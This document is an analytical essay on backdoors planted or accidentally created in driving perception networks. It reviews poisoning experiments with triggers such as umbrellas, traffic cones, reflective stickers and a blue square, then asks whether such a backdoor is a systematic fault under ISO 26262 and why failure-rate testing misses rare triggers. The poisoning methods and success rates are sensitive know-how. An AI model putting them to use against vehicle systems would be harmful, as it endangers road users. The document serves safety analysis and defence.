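The umbrella experiment comes closest to testing the accidental version of the stop-sign example, in which a labelling contractor's instruction creates the backdoor. An instruction given in good faith to skip people under umbrellas, perhaps because the umbrella hides part of the body, could have produced the same label files and therefore the same training loss. Zhao and colleagues also varied the number of mislabelled pictures and found that the attack success rate levelled off once these pictures made up about 0.9% of the training set, or roughly 1,100 photographs. A mistake on that scale could plausibly come from a written instruction that many annotators follow, but less plausibly from one person's slips.

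Ordinary objects in public datasets can serve as triggers. In *Natural Backdoor Datasets*, Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2022) searched ImageNet and Open Images, two large photograph collections, for objects that often appear next to many other things. Their candidates included jeans, chain-link fences, doormats, wheels and chairs. They then mislabelled every picture in which, for example, jeans appeared beside a guitar or a motorcycle, and trained networks on the result. The mislabelled pictures made up about a fifth of the training set.

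On Open Images, the resulting networks gave the chosen wrong answer on 68% of pictures containing the trigger object, and their clean accuracy was 72%. Networks trained without the wrong labels had a clean accuracy of 79% and never gave the chosen answer in response to the trigger. The photographs therefore already contained the trigger objects, but the backdoor appeared only after the researchers changed the labels, even though the name "natural backdoor datasets" can suggest that the datasets already contained working backdoors.

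Other researchers use "natural backdoor" for a weakness that arises without any wrong labels. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) compares backdoors to security holes in software, some of which are planted but many of which come from programmers' mistakes. It hypothesizes that backdoors likewise exist widely in networks trained on clean data. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) gives an example from ImageNet in which adding a tennis ball to a picture can make a network classify the whole picture as "tennis ball", although nobody tampered with the data. This is a mild case, since the picture does then contain a tennis ball. The paper argues more broadly that, without strong assumptions about what the data should look like, one cannot distinguish a planted trigger from a feature that occurs naturally in the data.

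This argument connects accidental backdoors with shortcut learning, in which a network relies on a feature that predicts the labels in training but has little to do with the task. The network that used snow as evidence of a bear had learned a shortcut. Most shortcuts are too broad to count as backdoors. Snow is common, so a test set with a few dogs in snow would lower the network's score and reveal the problem. A shortcut becomes an accidental backdoor when the feature is specific enough and rare enough in testing that normal performance hardly changes. The sticker on signs awaiting removal meets both conditions.

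A planted backdoor can also be set off by accident. *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020), an earlier paper by some of the researchers behind *Natural Backdoor Datasets*, tested face-recognition networks whose triggers were sunglasses or a bandana. Everyday accessories such as headbands and scarves often set off the bandana backdoor. The sunglasses backdoor had a low rate of false activations, which the researchers traced to clean training pictures of three people in ordinary glasses. Those pictures had taught the network that ordinary glasses were not the trigger. In the stop-sign example, the detector may ignore other stickers only if the training data include signs that carry other stickers and are labelled with boxes.

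These experiments show that mislabelled ordinary objects can become triggers and that some networks have trigger-like weaknesses without tampering. They used general photographs and faces, not driving data, and did not link an accidental backdoor to a missed sign or a collision. It is still unknown how often labelling mistakes in real driving datasets are consistent enough to create a backdoor.

### Experiments from 2025 and 2026

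The table gives figures from five recent studies of lane detection, lidar and object detection. Ranges cover different networks, datasets or attack goals. The figures from Dunnett and colleagues are for attacks that make traffic signs disappear.

| Study | Task | Poisoned share of training data | Effect on clean performance | Attack success on dataset images | Attack success with real objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
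| Liao and colleagues | Lane detection | 10% | down 0.1 to 3.1 points | 67% to 95% | 57%, photographs on closed roads |
| Chaturvedi and colleagues | Lidar vehicle detection | 15% | mAP of about 90 with the backdoor | no separate figure | 90% to 96%, outdoor recordings |
| Zhao and colleagues | Everyday objects | 1.5% | down 0.9 points at most | no separate figure | 95% to almost 100%, phone videos |
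| Dunnett and colleagues | Traffic signs | 50%, plus a changed loss | down 1.3 to 6.1 points | 84% to 98% | 60% to 85%, photographs of signs |
| *DETOUR* | Everyday objects | 30% or 70% | down 0.1 to 7.8 points | 83% to 100% | no test in the main experiments |

The success rates are not directly comparable, because the researchers measured success differently. For attacks that shift or rotate lanes, Liao and colleagues count the points along a lane line that end up within 20 pixels of the attacker's intended position. Chaturvedi and colleagues mostly tested an attack that shrinks the box around a vehicle, and they report the percentage by which the box shrinks. A result of 94% means that the box lost 94% of its size, not that the attack worked in 94 cases out of 100. In a separate test of an attack meant to make boxes vanish, 95% of them did.

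Liao and colleagues, whose team includes researchers at the Chinese carmaker Changan, attacked lane detection using triggers that look natural on a road, either a patch of brown mud or a traffic cone. They used an image generator to blend the triggers into existing road pictures. Depending on the version, the trigger made the lane lines disappear, moved them 60 pixels sideways or rotated them by 9 degrees. Average success rates were 81% to 95% on a dataset of motorway scenes and 67% to 76% on one of crowded city streets. On the larger dataset, a poisoning rate of 10% means about 8,800 altered pictures.

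For the physical test, the researchers placed two kinds of cone on four closed roads and collected 100 images by day and night. On these images, a network with a backdoor that shifts the lanes it detects had an attack success rate of 57%, compared with 74% for the same type of attack on dataset images with the mud trigger. Artificial rain, blur or partial covering of the cone lowered the success rate from 57% to between 45% and 49%.

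**Lidar detection.** A lidar sensor measures distances with laser pulses and records how strongly each surface reflects them. As a backdoor trigger, Chaturvedi and colleagues used a small plate with a reflective coating, disguised as a "Baby on Board" sign in a car's rear window. They trained networks on KITTI, a public driving dataset, after simulating the sign's reflections in 15% of the recordings. They then built their own sensor rig and made about 500 recordings with a real sign on a vehicle at various distances and angles.

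Two earlier lidar attacks, which the team rebuilt with the same disguise, achieved only 34% to 50% on the same recordings. The researchers attribute the difference to their more accurate simulation of the material. Inexact matches could also trigger the backdoor. On one network, versions of the sign made only of paper had success rates of 46% to 51%, about half the rate for the coated plate. Many drivers have a similar sign in the rear window, so such a backdoor might affect cars unconnected to the attacker.

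**Traffic signs.** Dunnett and colleagues used a blue square as the trigger and tested their networks on photographs of physical signs that carried it. The networks missed the signs in 60% to 85% of cases. The researchers had poisoned half of the training data and added a penalty to the loss whenever the network recognised a sign with the trigger. A supplier of trained weights could do both, but someone who only contributes pictures to a dataset could do neither.

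They made this assumption because poisoned data alone had given unreliable results. When they repeated older disappearance attacks that change only the data, the success rate on physical signs ranged from below 1% to 72%, depending mainly on the type of network. Poisoning more of the data either helped too little or lowered normal performance enough for a user to notice.

They also found that earlier work had overstated the success of attacks that change an object's class, because a detector can draw two boxes around the same object. In tests on COCO, an older attack made the network report the attacker's class for more than 99% of the objects with a trigger, but the network still reported the correct class for 45% to 76% of them. In a car, such a detector could then report both a stop sign and a speed limit sign in the same place, and the outcome would depend on how the rest of the software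 resolves the conflict.

The result on data poisoning seems to contradict the umbrella experiment, in which changing the labels on 1.5% of the pictures was enough for success rates above 95%. But the blue square measured only a tenth of the sign's shorter side, and never more than 24 pixels, while an open umbrella is often as large as the person under it. Zhao and colleagues also tested only two detectors, both from the YOLO family, and the older attacks did comparatively well on a YOLO detector in the traffic-sign experiments too. The evidence suggests that mislabelled pictures of a stickered stop sign could create a reliable backdoor in some networks but almost no backdoor in others trained on the same data.

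**Everyday objects.** *DETOUR* tested how a trigger's position in the image affects whether it works. A network trained with the trigger always in the top left corner gave the attacker's answer 85% of the time when the trigger was there, but only about 4% of the time on average across positions over the whole image. With a mug as the trigger, inserted at many positions and sizes during training, the average across all positions was 83%. All the test images were digital composites. Performance on normal images fell by up to 2.2 points for five of the six attack goals and by 7.8 points for the sixth.

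Zhao and colleagues used a phone to film nine videos of people with umbrellas, about 17,100 frames in total, in light that ranged from indoor lamps to strong sun and at distances of 1 to 17 metres. The backdoor also worked with a person and an umbrella that had not appeared in the other videos. It sometimes activated when the umbrella was not quite in the trigger position. This happened on average in 0.5% to 3.9% of such frames, and in 11% in one video. People under umbrellas are common in the rain, so a car with this backdoor would encounter the trigger even with no attacker present.

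Triggers can also be much narrower. *Poisoning the Pixels* describes a backdoor that activates only when the trigger is attached to a particular kind of object, such as the back of a red car. A tester who put the right sticker on a blue car would see normal behaviour.

### Tests on real roads and in vehicles

No backdoored network steered or braked a vehicle in any of the five studies in the table. The lane experiment came closest to a road test because the cones stood on real roads, but the researchers evaluated the network on single images. The lidar experiment used a real vehicle as the sensors' target, and the network controlled nothing. The umbrella videos contain no traffic, and the traffic-sign test used photographs.

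It is hard to predict what a car will do on the road from an attack's success rate on single images. A camera takes many pictures as the car approaches a junction, and a network that misses a stop sign in 57% of them might still detect it in enough of the others for the car to brake. But the misses are unlikely to be independent. The angle, light and distance change gradually from one picture to the next, so a trigger that works in one will often work in the next several.

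*BadDreamer* (2026) followed the error as far as the planned path. It tested a backdoor in a world model, a network that predicts what the camera will see next so that a second network can plan a route. The trigger was a particular rider on the road. When the rider appeared, the system without the backdoor planned a cautious move to the left, while the system with it predicted a clear road and planned to drive straight on. The backdoor worked more reliably when the rider was visible in all four preceding frames than in only some of them. The changed plan shows that a false perception can reach the driving decision in a system of this design, although no car drove the predicted path.

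The researchers in all these experiments trained the backdoored networks themselves, so the results show what is possible but not whether any production vehicle contains a backdoor. Outsiders would find that hard to establish, since carmakers and suppliers rarely publish their networks' weights or training data, and a search would have to cover triggers that nobody has described. Accident reports would not settle the question either. If a car ran a stop sign because of a sticker, investigators would see that the detector missed a sign, which also happens in networks without a backdoor. They would have reason to suspect the sticker only if several cars missed signs that carried it, or if the detector recognized the sign once the sticker was removed.

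## Whether a backdoor meets the definition of a systematic fault

Under ISO 26262, a systematic fault is an abnormal condition whose failure occurs deterministically and which only process or design measures can prevent. The stop-sign backdoor fairly clearly meets the determinism and prevention criteria. It is harder to decide whether the backdoor is an abnormal condition, because the network's behavior matches its training data.

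### The backdoor as fault, error and failure

In the stop-sign detector, the fault is the network's learned response to the sticker, which is stored in its weights. When a sign with the sticker comes into view, the network draws no box around it, and this wrong output is the error. The failure is that the detector no longer does what its makers intended. If nothing else in the car detects the sign, the car drives through the junction, and the failure has reached the vehicle level.

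Until such a sign appears, the fault has no effect. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) calls a fault dormant while it causes no error and active when it does. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) also calls backdoors "dormant" during normal testing. It is the final report of TrojAI, a research programme on backdoors run by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency.

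*Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning* (2020) uses "failure" more narrowly than ISO 26262, treating a wrong answer as only an error and a failure as the complete loss of a component's ability to perform its function. Under that definition, a detector that misses one kind of stop sign would not have failed. ISO 26262 does not require a complete loss and includes temporary failures, so missing one sign for a few seconds counts as a failure.

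### Whether the failure is deterministic

After training, the weights no longer change, and the car's computer performs the same multiplications and additions on every image. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, analyses a similar network, which detects no-entry signs at airports so that a warning system can alert taxiing pilots. Pai calls a network static if it does not keep learning in use. A static network always gives the same response to an identical input, so if it gets an image wrong once, it will get that image wrong every time.

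An attack success rate below 100% does not contradict this. In the earlier example, the detector missed 190 of 200 signs with the sticker. If the testers run the same 200 images again, the detector will miss the same 190 signs. In the other 10 images, the sticker may be too small or blurred to trigger the backdoor. The 95% rate depends on which images are in the test set, so the same weights would give a different rate on a different mix of images.

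On the road, a camera never records exactly the same image twice. If two cars approach the sign a minute apart, small differences in angle and light may cause one to detect it and the other to miss it. This looks random to the people inside, but ISO 26262 already includes systematic faults that look random, such as the timing irregularities that lead to intermittent faults.

If the software combines several frames, "identical input" means the same whole sequence of frames. Even with identical input, parallel processors may add numbers in varying order, which changes the rounding and could change whether the system detects a sign when its confidence is almost exactly at the threshold. Neither effect explains why a detector finds nearly all ordinary signs but misses nearly all signs with a particular sticker.

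### The cause and its remedy

The cause of the backdoor in the example is 200 pictures in which stop signs carry the sticker but have no boxes. In the experiment by Wenger and colleagues, the backdoor did not appear when the labels were correct, which supports this kind of causal claim.

To remove the cause, engineers have to correct the labels and retrain the network, or change the weights in some other way. Salay and Czarnecki propose a procedure for resolving failures of machine-learning components, in which engineers ask whether they can address the failure by changing the data, the input features, the model, or the training procedure, and whether a fault-tolerance technique in the software architecture would help. All these remedies change the design or the development process, as the definition requires.

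Reese and colleagues report that removing a known backdoor from a network without damaging its normal performance is an unsolved problem, and that defenders cannot be certain a treated network is clean. This difficulty does not change the classification, which depends on the kind of measure and not on how well it works. Engineers who know which pictures are bad can also discard the network and train a new one with clean data and clean starting weights.

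Peeling the sticker off the sign prevents the failure without any change to the car, but only at that junction. Every car still has the fault and will miss the next sign with the same sticker. A general rule against putting such stickers on working signs would prevent more failures, but it would be a change of operational procedure, which ISO also lists among the ways to eliminate a systematic failure.

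### Why a backdoor is not a random hardware fault

A manufacturer copies one file of weights into every car of a model, so each car has the backdoor when it leaves the factory or receives the software update that contains it. Presence in every copy from the start is a strong sign that a fault is not random, although the definition does not require it of a systematic fault. A badly adjusted soldering machine, for instance, may affect only one week's production.

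Unlike a random hardware fault, the backdoor does not arise during the car's life, and a ten-year-old car reacts to the sticker the same way a new one does. Suppose a car fails to recognize a sign with the sticker, and the workshop swaps its camera computer with one from another car of the same model. If a worn memory cell caused the failure, the problem moves to the other car with the computer, whereas if the backdoor caused it, both cars miss the sign before and after the swap.

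The fault is in the car long before the car first encounters the sticker. Only the date of that encounter is unpredictable, and across a large fleet these dates might resemble the failure dates of a hardware part.

A damaged weight differs from a backdoor. Salay and colleagues say that a random change to a neuron's connection in an operating network only appears to be a machine-learning fault, and is really a conventional fault in the software that runs the network. They contrast it with faults in the training set, which are specific to machine learning. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, similarly separates hardware and software faults in the platform that executes a network from weaknesses in the trained network.

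A cosmic particle can flip one bit of a weight stored in memory. If the weight is 0.5, stored as a standard 32-bit floating-point number, flipping the least significant bit changes it by about 0.00000006, which has a negligible effect on detection. Flipping the highest exponent bit changes the weight to about 1.7 × 10³⁸, which may make the network's output useless for every image. The flip affects one car at an unpredictable moment, and engineers can estimate how often such flips occur. Reloading the original file repairs the damage.

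A network damaged by a flipped bit also gives the same wrong output for the same image as long as the bit stays flipped in memory, so determinism alone does not distinguish a systematic fault from a random hardware fault. The two differ in how they arise and what removes them. Reloading the network's file corrects the flipped bit but not a backdoor, which is in the file itself. A checksum, a number calculated from the file to reveal later changes, does not detect the backdoor either, because the manufacturer calculated it from weights that already contained the backdoor.

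An attacker can also flip bits on purpose. Avižienis and colleagues give the example of someone heating a memory chip with a hairdryer to cause errors that defeat the software's security, which they class as a malicious, human-made hardware fault. It fits ISO's random class badly because the attacker chooses when it happens, so it doesn't follow a distribution that engineers can measure. In the 2023 attack in which a single flipped bit activates a backdoor, the weakness in the weights is systematic, but the flip may be sabotage or, very rarely, chance.

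### The objection that machine learning is random

*Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) argues that machine learning breaks the assumption that software has only systematic faults. Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues wrote it for a French working group with members from companies including Airbus, Renault and the railway operator SNCF. The paper distinguishes random measurement errors, which vary when someone repeats the same measurement, from systematic ones, which give the same wrong value every time. ISO 26262 deals with both types in hardware, but only with the systematic type in software. The paper argues that machine-learning models have both types because they are all "stochastic by nature", and concludes that software standards in their current form do not apply to machine learning.

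Kaiser, Griessl and colleagues (2022) reach a similar view in *VEDLIoT*, which describes an EU project on energy-efficient deep learning. They say that because deep learning is probabilistic, software faults can no longer be assumed to be purely systematic. Their reasons are that nobody can guarantee that a network will perform as intended, and that its behaviour depends on its training and validation data.

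Here, "random" can describe the network's training or the inputs it receives on the road, but neither kind of randomness makes the finished network random.

**Training.** A training program usually starts from random weights and shuffles the pictures, and the pictures themselves are a sample of all the pictures that developers could have collected. Delseny and colleagues refer to this when they mention the bias-variance problem. For a given image x, statisticians write it as

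E[(f_D(x) − g(x))²] = (E[f_D(x)] − g(x))² + Var[f_D(x)]

Here g(x) is the correct answer, D is a training set, f_D is the network trained on it, and E is the average over all training sets developers might have used. The first term on the right is the squared bias, and the second is the variance.

Suppose ten teams each train a detector, and seven of them use the contractor's mislabelled pictures. For one image of a sign with the sticker, those seven detectors report the sign with a confidence of 0 and the other three with a confidence of 1. The correct answer is 1. The average confidence is 0.3, so the squared bias is 0.49, the variance is 0.21, and the average squared error is 0.70. A carmaker installs only one of the ten detectors, so in its cars the confidence for this image is either always 0 or always 1. The variance of 0.21 describes differences between the ten detectors.

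The working group defines a random error as one that gives different values when someone repeats the measurement. Testing the same detector on the same image again gives the same value, so the error is systematic by that definition.

ISO 26262 defines a systematic fault by how it leads to a failure, not by how predictably people or tools create it. The same bad data may produce a backdoor in one training run and not in another. Similarly, if two programmers read the same ambiguous document, one may write a correct program and the other may use the wrong unit of speed, and nobody can predict which of them will make the mistake. ISO 26262 still treats the wrong unit as a systematic fault.

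Chance also determines which signs a car encounters. Pai therefore defines a deterministic network's failure probability as the sum of the probabilities of all the inputs it gets wrong. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) likewise holds that software fails systematically, but that engineers can estimate how likely the remaining systematic faults are to become active. Such estimates are also possible for ordinary software, so they do not put neural networks in a different class.

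A few networks are random in use. Some designs process each image several times, switching off a random selection of connections each time, and compare the results to estimate the network's uncertainty. A backdoor in such a network might make it miss the sign in the same image in nine runs out of ten. The weights would then fix the probability of a miss but not the outcome of each run, so the response would be deterministic only in a looser sense. This exception is narrow and does not apply to the stop-sign detector.

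Part of the objection still holds. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components toward accordance with functional safety standards* (2020) points out that a network's outputs can be wrong even if its developers fully followed a reliable process. This is a good reason to doubt that the methods in ISO 26262 are sufficient for neural networks, but a weaker reason to place the faults in another class, because the definition does not guarantee that the methods will succeed.

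The objection also applies better to a network's ordinary mistakes than to backdoors. The detector without a backdoor missed 8 of the 200 signs with the sticker, and engineers may never find a picture or decision that explains those misses. The backdoored detector's 182 additional misses come from one set of wrong labels. Delseny and colleagues contrast a model's uncertainty with "engineering faults", and give examples of faults that include an incorrect decision and a mistake in specification or design. The labelling contractor's instruction fits that description. However, Delseny and colleagues did not apply the distinction to backdoors, since they left cybersecurity out of their scope, and they present their discussion of probability as unfinished.

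### If the training data is the specification

A more difficult objection is that a backdoor may not be "abnormal", as the definition requires. Developers of perception networks use the training set in place of a full specification, and Salay and colleagues observe that a trained network is "correct by construction" with respect to that set, within the limits of the model and the learning algorithm. In the stop-sign example, none of the training pictures with the sticker has a box around the sign, so a network that ignores such signs reproduces its data faithfully. If the data is the specification, that network meets it, and a network that reported those signs would deviate from it.

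*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* gives a statistical basis to the objection that a backdoor is not a fault. It argues that planted triggers can't be told apart from natural features without further assumptions. The paper defines a feature as any yes-or-no property of an image, so "has cat ears" and "has the red square that an attacker added" are both features. In one experiment, the researchers pasted hats onto pictures of cats and kept the label "cat". The trained network then tended to classify pictures of other things as cats when a hat was added. Every label in that dataset was correct, and the pictures looked fairly plausible.

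*Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* reports similar weaknesses in published image and language networks that others had trained on clean data. Their training data contains no poisoned pictures that an investigator could call the abnormal condition. The taxonomy *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Microsoft, 2019) has a category for outcomes that are "formally correct but completely unsafe". If the data is the specification, the stop-sign backdoor belongs in that category, and there is no fault to address under ISO 26262.

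One argument for calling the backdoor a specification fault is that a carmaker has other specifications besides the training set. Salay and colleagues note that engineers can state a high-level requirement completely, such as "identify pedestrians", and trace it to the hazards. They can also write requirements for the data and check the pictures against them. For the stop-sign detector, the requirements might be that it must report every stop sign in force and that annotators must draw a box around each one. The 200 pictures then violate the data requirement, and the network trained on them violates the high-level one.

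Engineers have long known faults of this kind from ordinary software, where a program can follow its specification exactly and still be dangerous because the specification is wrong. Avižienis and colleagues judge failure by what the system is for, not by its written description. If a system does what the description says and the result is unacceptable, the failure reveals a specification fault. They admit that people may recognise such a failure only from its consequences, and may disagree about whether it is a failure. eInfochips' *Automotive Functional Safety ISO26262 FAULTS and FAILURES*, an engineering company's introduction to the standard, also counts specification faults as systematic and gives incorrect customer requirements as an example.

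The wording of ISO 26262 mostly supports this second reading. ISO defines an error as a discrepancy from the "true, specified or theoretically correct value". There is a stop sign at the junction, so the missing box is an error whatever the training data contains. The 2011 vocabulary had a note that incorrect specification is a source of failure, which ISO deleted in 2018. The deletion is only weak evidence against this reading, because ISO's guidance volume of the same year still names specification issues as a cause of systematic faults.

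ISO also notes that an error can arise from unforeseen operating conditions as well as from a fault. Calling the sticker an unforeseen condition does not rule out the backdoor as a fault, because the sticker explains the misses only together with the network's learned reaction to it. A detector without the backdoor finds 192 of the 200 signs under the same condition.

The second reading depends on somebody having written a suitable requirement. Burton considers it infeasible to specify the correct output for every possible input, and proposes a contract of this form instead:

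for every input i: A(i) ⇒ G(i, M(i))

A is a set of assumptions about the input i, M(i) is the machine-learning system's output, and G is the condition that output must meet when those assumptions hold. For the stop-sign detector, A could be that the image shows a stop sign in force, at least 20 pixels high and at least three-quarters visible, and G could be that the output contains a box around it. When a small sticker triggers the backdoor, A still holds because most of the sign is visible, but G does not because the output has no box around the sign, so the backdoor breaks the contract.

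Testing against a requirement for average performance would not reveal the backdoor. Suppose the carmaker requires only that the detector find 95% of all stop signs, and one sign in a thousand has the sticker. A detector that finds 96% of ordinary signs and 5% of those with the sticker finds 95.9% overall, which meets the requirement. Burton also mentions requirements on how errors are distributed, such as a maximum number of successive errors or an equal share of errors across classes of input. The backdoor would violate such a requirement if the engineers treated signs with stickers as a separate class.

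In Burton's framework, ISO 26262 covers faults in the execution platform, and ISO 21448 covers weaknesses in what the network has learned. Burton does not use this contract to bring trained networks under ISO 26262.

The second reading is more convincing for the stop-sign example, because the labels contradict the purpose of the detector. It is less convincing for the pasted hats, where every label is correct. The fault would have to lie in the choice of pictures, and an assessor could call that choice abnormal only if there were a requirement that hats also appear with things other than cats. The first reading is stronger for a trigger-like weakness in a network trained on carefully chosen and correctly labelled data.

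### Whether intent matters

ISO's definition of a systematic fault does not mention intent. Avižienis and colleagues do include it, in a scheme that classifies every fault from eight viewpoints:

- whether it arises during development or during use
- whether it is inside or outside the system
- whether nature or people caused it
- whether it affects hardware or software
- whether the person responsible had a malicious objective
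- whether that person acted deliberately
- whether the cause was an accident or incompetence
- whether it is permanent or transient

"Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing" classifies faults by eight two-way choices, which give 256 combinations, and lists 31 of them as likely. It classes Trojan horses, trapdoors and logic bombs (hidden code that stays dormant until a certain time or condition) as malicious logic and counts them among the development faults. A backdoor from poisoned data closely resembles a logic bomb because it enters the software during development, remains there permanently and stays dormant until its trigger appears.

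The accidental version of the stop-sign backdoor is classified the same way, except from the viewpoints that concern the people involved. The contractor who told staff to skip signs awaiting removal acted deliberately but without malice, which Avižienis and colleagues call a bad decision. They define a mistake as an action the person did not intend, such as an annotator forgetting to draw the boxes. They also list unwarranted assumptions among the sources of specification faults, and the contractor assumed that a sticker always means a sign is out of use. It might take a board of inquiry to decide whether the contractor's decision was an accident or incompetence.

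These differences may not be visible in the network. If an attacker and a careless contractor deliver identical pictures and label files, and training starts from the same weights and uses the data in the same order, it produces the same detector. That detector misses the same signs, and correcting the same labels removes the backdoor. If intent were part of the definition, two identical detectors would belong to different fault classes, and an assessor could not classify either without knowing who made the labels and why.

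Reese and colleagues found the boundary between deliberate backdoors and accidental flaws hard to draw in practice too. They define an AI trojan as a malicious, intentionally embedded backdoor, but researchers in their programme also found "natural trojans", which networks acquire from shortcuts in the data. An attacker may be able to exploit these like planted triggers. Some methods the researchers developed against sabotage also helped to find and fix ordinary safety flaws.

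Intent is still worth recording. The Microsoft taxonomy divides all machine-learning failures into intentional and unintentional ones, and an organisation that suspects sabotage has to investigate its suppliers as well as its data. An attacker can also choose a trigger that testers are unlikely to try, and can decide when to use it. In the scheme of Avižienis and colleagues, a person who puts the sticker on a sign at a busy junction adds a separate fault, which is external and occurs during use. That fault can do harm only because the network already has an internal weakness, so the same crash can involve both a malicious act and a systematic fault in the car.

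### The definition applied clause by clause

The table applies the definitions to both versions of the stop-sign backdoor and, for contrast, to a chance bit flip in one weight.

| Test | Planted backdoor | Accidental backdoor | Chance bit flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there an abnormal condition that can cause a failure? | Yes, judged by the purpose of the detector; no, if the training data is the whole specification | Same, but harder to show if every label is correct | Yes |
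| Is the failure deterministic? | Yes, for identical input and fixed weights | Yes, for identical input and fixed weights | Yes, while the flipped bit remains |
| Does removal need a change of design or process? | Yes, such as corrected data and retraining | Yes, such as corrected labelling rules and retraining | No, reloading the file is enough |
| Is it in every copy from release? (typical, not required) | Yes | Yes | No, it appears in one car during use |
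| Does it arise unpredictably during the life of the hardware? | No | No | Yes |
| Class under ISO 26262 | Systematic, if a requirement beyond the training data applies | Systematic, on the same condition | Random hardware fault |

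## Whether a backdoor can be given a failure rate

ISO 26262 does not assign failure rates to systematic faults, but engineers estimate failure probabilities for perception networks because chance determines which images a car encounters. Such an estimate accounts for a backdoor only while the trigger stays as common on the road as it was when the engineers collected their test images.

### Treating inputs as random draws

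As a formula, Pai's failure probability for a network f is

P(failure) = Σ 1_f(x) · P(x)

Here 1_f(x) is 1 if the network gets x wrong and 0 if it gets x right. P(x) is the probability of encountering x in use, which depends on the road and not on the network. Together, these probabilities form the operating distribution. If hedges half-cover one stop sign in a thousand, and a detector misses exactly those signs, its failure probability is 0.001. Trimming the hedges lowers that probability without changing the network's weights.

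Nobody can list every possible image, so engineers draw a sample and count the misses. Pai calculates that 26,393 independent images are enough to be 99.9% sure that the measured miss rate is within 0.012 of the true one. *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning* proposes adding a margin to the measured error to allow for images the network has not seen. It also conjectures that engineers could give each driving context its own failure probability, as they do for hardware at different temperatures.

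All these methods assume that the sample comes from the distribution the car will encounter. Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, tested a lidar detector when this assumption fails. They set its uncertainty threshold to keep the share of false detections below a given limit, with a statistical guarantee, and then used the same threshold under other conditions. Counting every frame as independent, they found that the detector exceeded some of the limits when conditions changed to rain or greater distance. But frames from one recording resemble each other. When Patel and Jung counted whole recordings instead, the two public datasets were too small to show that the detector met any limit, and they no longer showed that it exceeded one.

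### A numerical target for stop signs

*Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, from the Fraunhofer Institute for Experimental Software Engineering, works through such an estimate for a component that recognises stop signs on German roads. The component may miss a sign without warning in at most 0.2% of cases, and the evidence must show this with 99.99% confidence. In a test with 100,000 images of stop signs, 0.2% would be 200 misses, but the component passes only with fewer than 149, because a component with a true miss rate above 0.2% could miss fewer than 200 by chance.

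The researchers then adjust the target for things that a test on good images leaves out. They assume that the car is outside its tested conditions in 0.05% of cases, for example because it has crossed into France, and that it then misses every sign. Runtime checks that catch some of the misses relax the target. The researchers also assume that 0.1% of the test labels are wrong and that every wrong label hides a miss.

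| What the calculation includes | Highest permitted failure probability in the test | The same with 0.1% wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| Test result only | 0.0020 | 0.0010 |
| Plus use outside the tested conditions | 0.0015 | 0.0005 |
| Plus a runtime check that catches 30% of misses | 0.0021 | 0.0011 |
| Plus a location check that detects driving abroad | 0.0025 | 0.0015 |

With wrong labels included, the limit in the first row falls from 149 misses to 64.

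This calculation could miss a backdoor in two places. The share of use outside the tested conditions is estimated from fleet data and expert judgement, and neither can be used to predict that someone will start putting stickers on signs. The share of wrong labels is estimated by comparing annotators' labels, which finds individual slips but not errors caused by an instruction they all follow. In the accidental version of the stop-sign example, the annotators all agree because they all leave the stickered signs unboxed. If the same contractor labels the test images, those signs are not counted as stop signs, and the test records no misses.

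### Pai's twelve images

Pai starts from the other end, with a safety objective for the whole system, and derives what the network must achieve. The airport warning system may fail to confirm a no-entry sign in at most 2 of 10,000 taxi operations. The network examines 12 images during an approach, and the system confirms a sign if the network finds it in at least 6 of them. If p is the probability of missing the sign in one image, and the images are independent, the probability of seven or more misses is

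P(no confirmation) = Σ C(12, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(12 − k), for k = 7 to 12

C(12, k) is the number of ways to choose k of 12 images. At p = 0.1 the result is about 0.00005, and at p = 0.124 it reaches the limit of 0.0002. Pai therefore requires a miss probability of at most 0.1 per image.

The derivation treats the misses of a deterministic network as random failures, like those of a hardware part. Pai acknowledges that this departs from aviation practice, which includes only hardware failures in such calculations. The derivation also assumes that the camera works, that no other object resembles a no-entry sign, that the operating distribution stays stable, and that no adversarial change enters the images before they reach the network.

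Pai concedes that successive images of one sign are not independent, but argues that the formula only sets the requirements and that engineers must verify them with realistic image sequences. This dependence matters for a backdoor. Suppose a network detects 99 out of 100 signs in every image and misses the other one in all twelve. Its miss probability per image is 0.01, a tenth of the permitted maximum, but the system fails to confirm one sign in 100, which is 50 times the limit. Testing on whole approaches to signs would reveal this if the test included enough signs of the kind the network misses.

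### An invented test with 300,000 stop signs

The figures in this example are invented. A carmaker records 300,000 independent encounters with stop signs, and its detector misses none of them. As with failure-free hours of software testing, the upper limit on the miss probability p at 95% confidence is the value that gives a clean record over n encounters a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n = 3/300,000 = 1 in 100,000

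Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving*, which describes how BMW validated its first Level 3 system, uses a different formula, (failures + 1)/(trials + 2). For the invented test, this formula gives about 1 in 300,000, which is an average estimate and not an upper limit.

Now suppose that the detector has the stop-sign backdoor, and that the sticker occurs in one encounter in ten million. The chance that the test contains it at least once is

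1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^300,000 ≈ 3%

The carmaker would need about 30 million encounters for a 95% chance of seeing the sticker even once.

The bound of 1 in 100,000 is still correct. Missing every sign with the sticker would add only one miss in ten million encounters, a hundredth of the bound. But if somebody then puts the sticker on a sign at a junction where 2,000 cars with this detector pass each day, every one of them encounters the trigger. If the backdoor works 95% of the time, about 1,900 cars miss the sign on the first day. From the bound, the engineers would have expected at most one miss there in 50 days.

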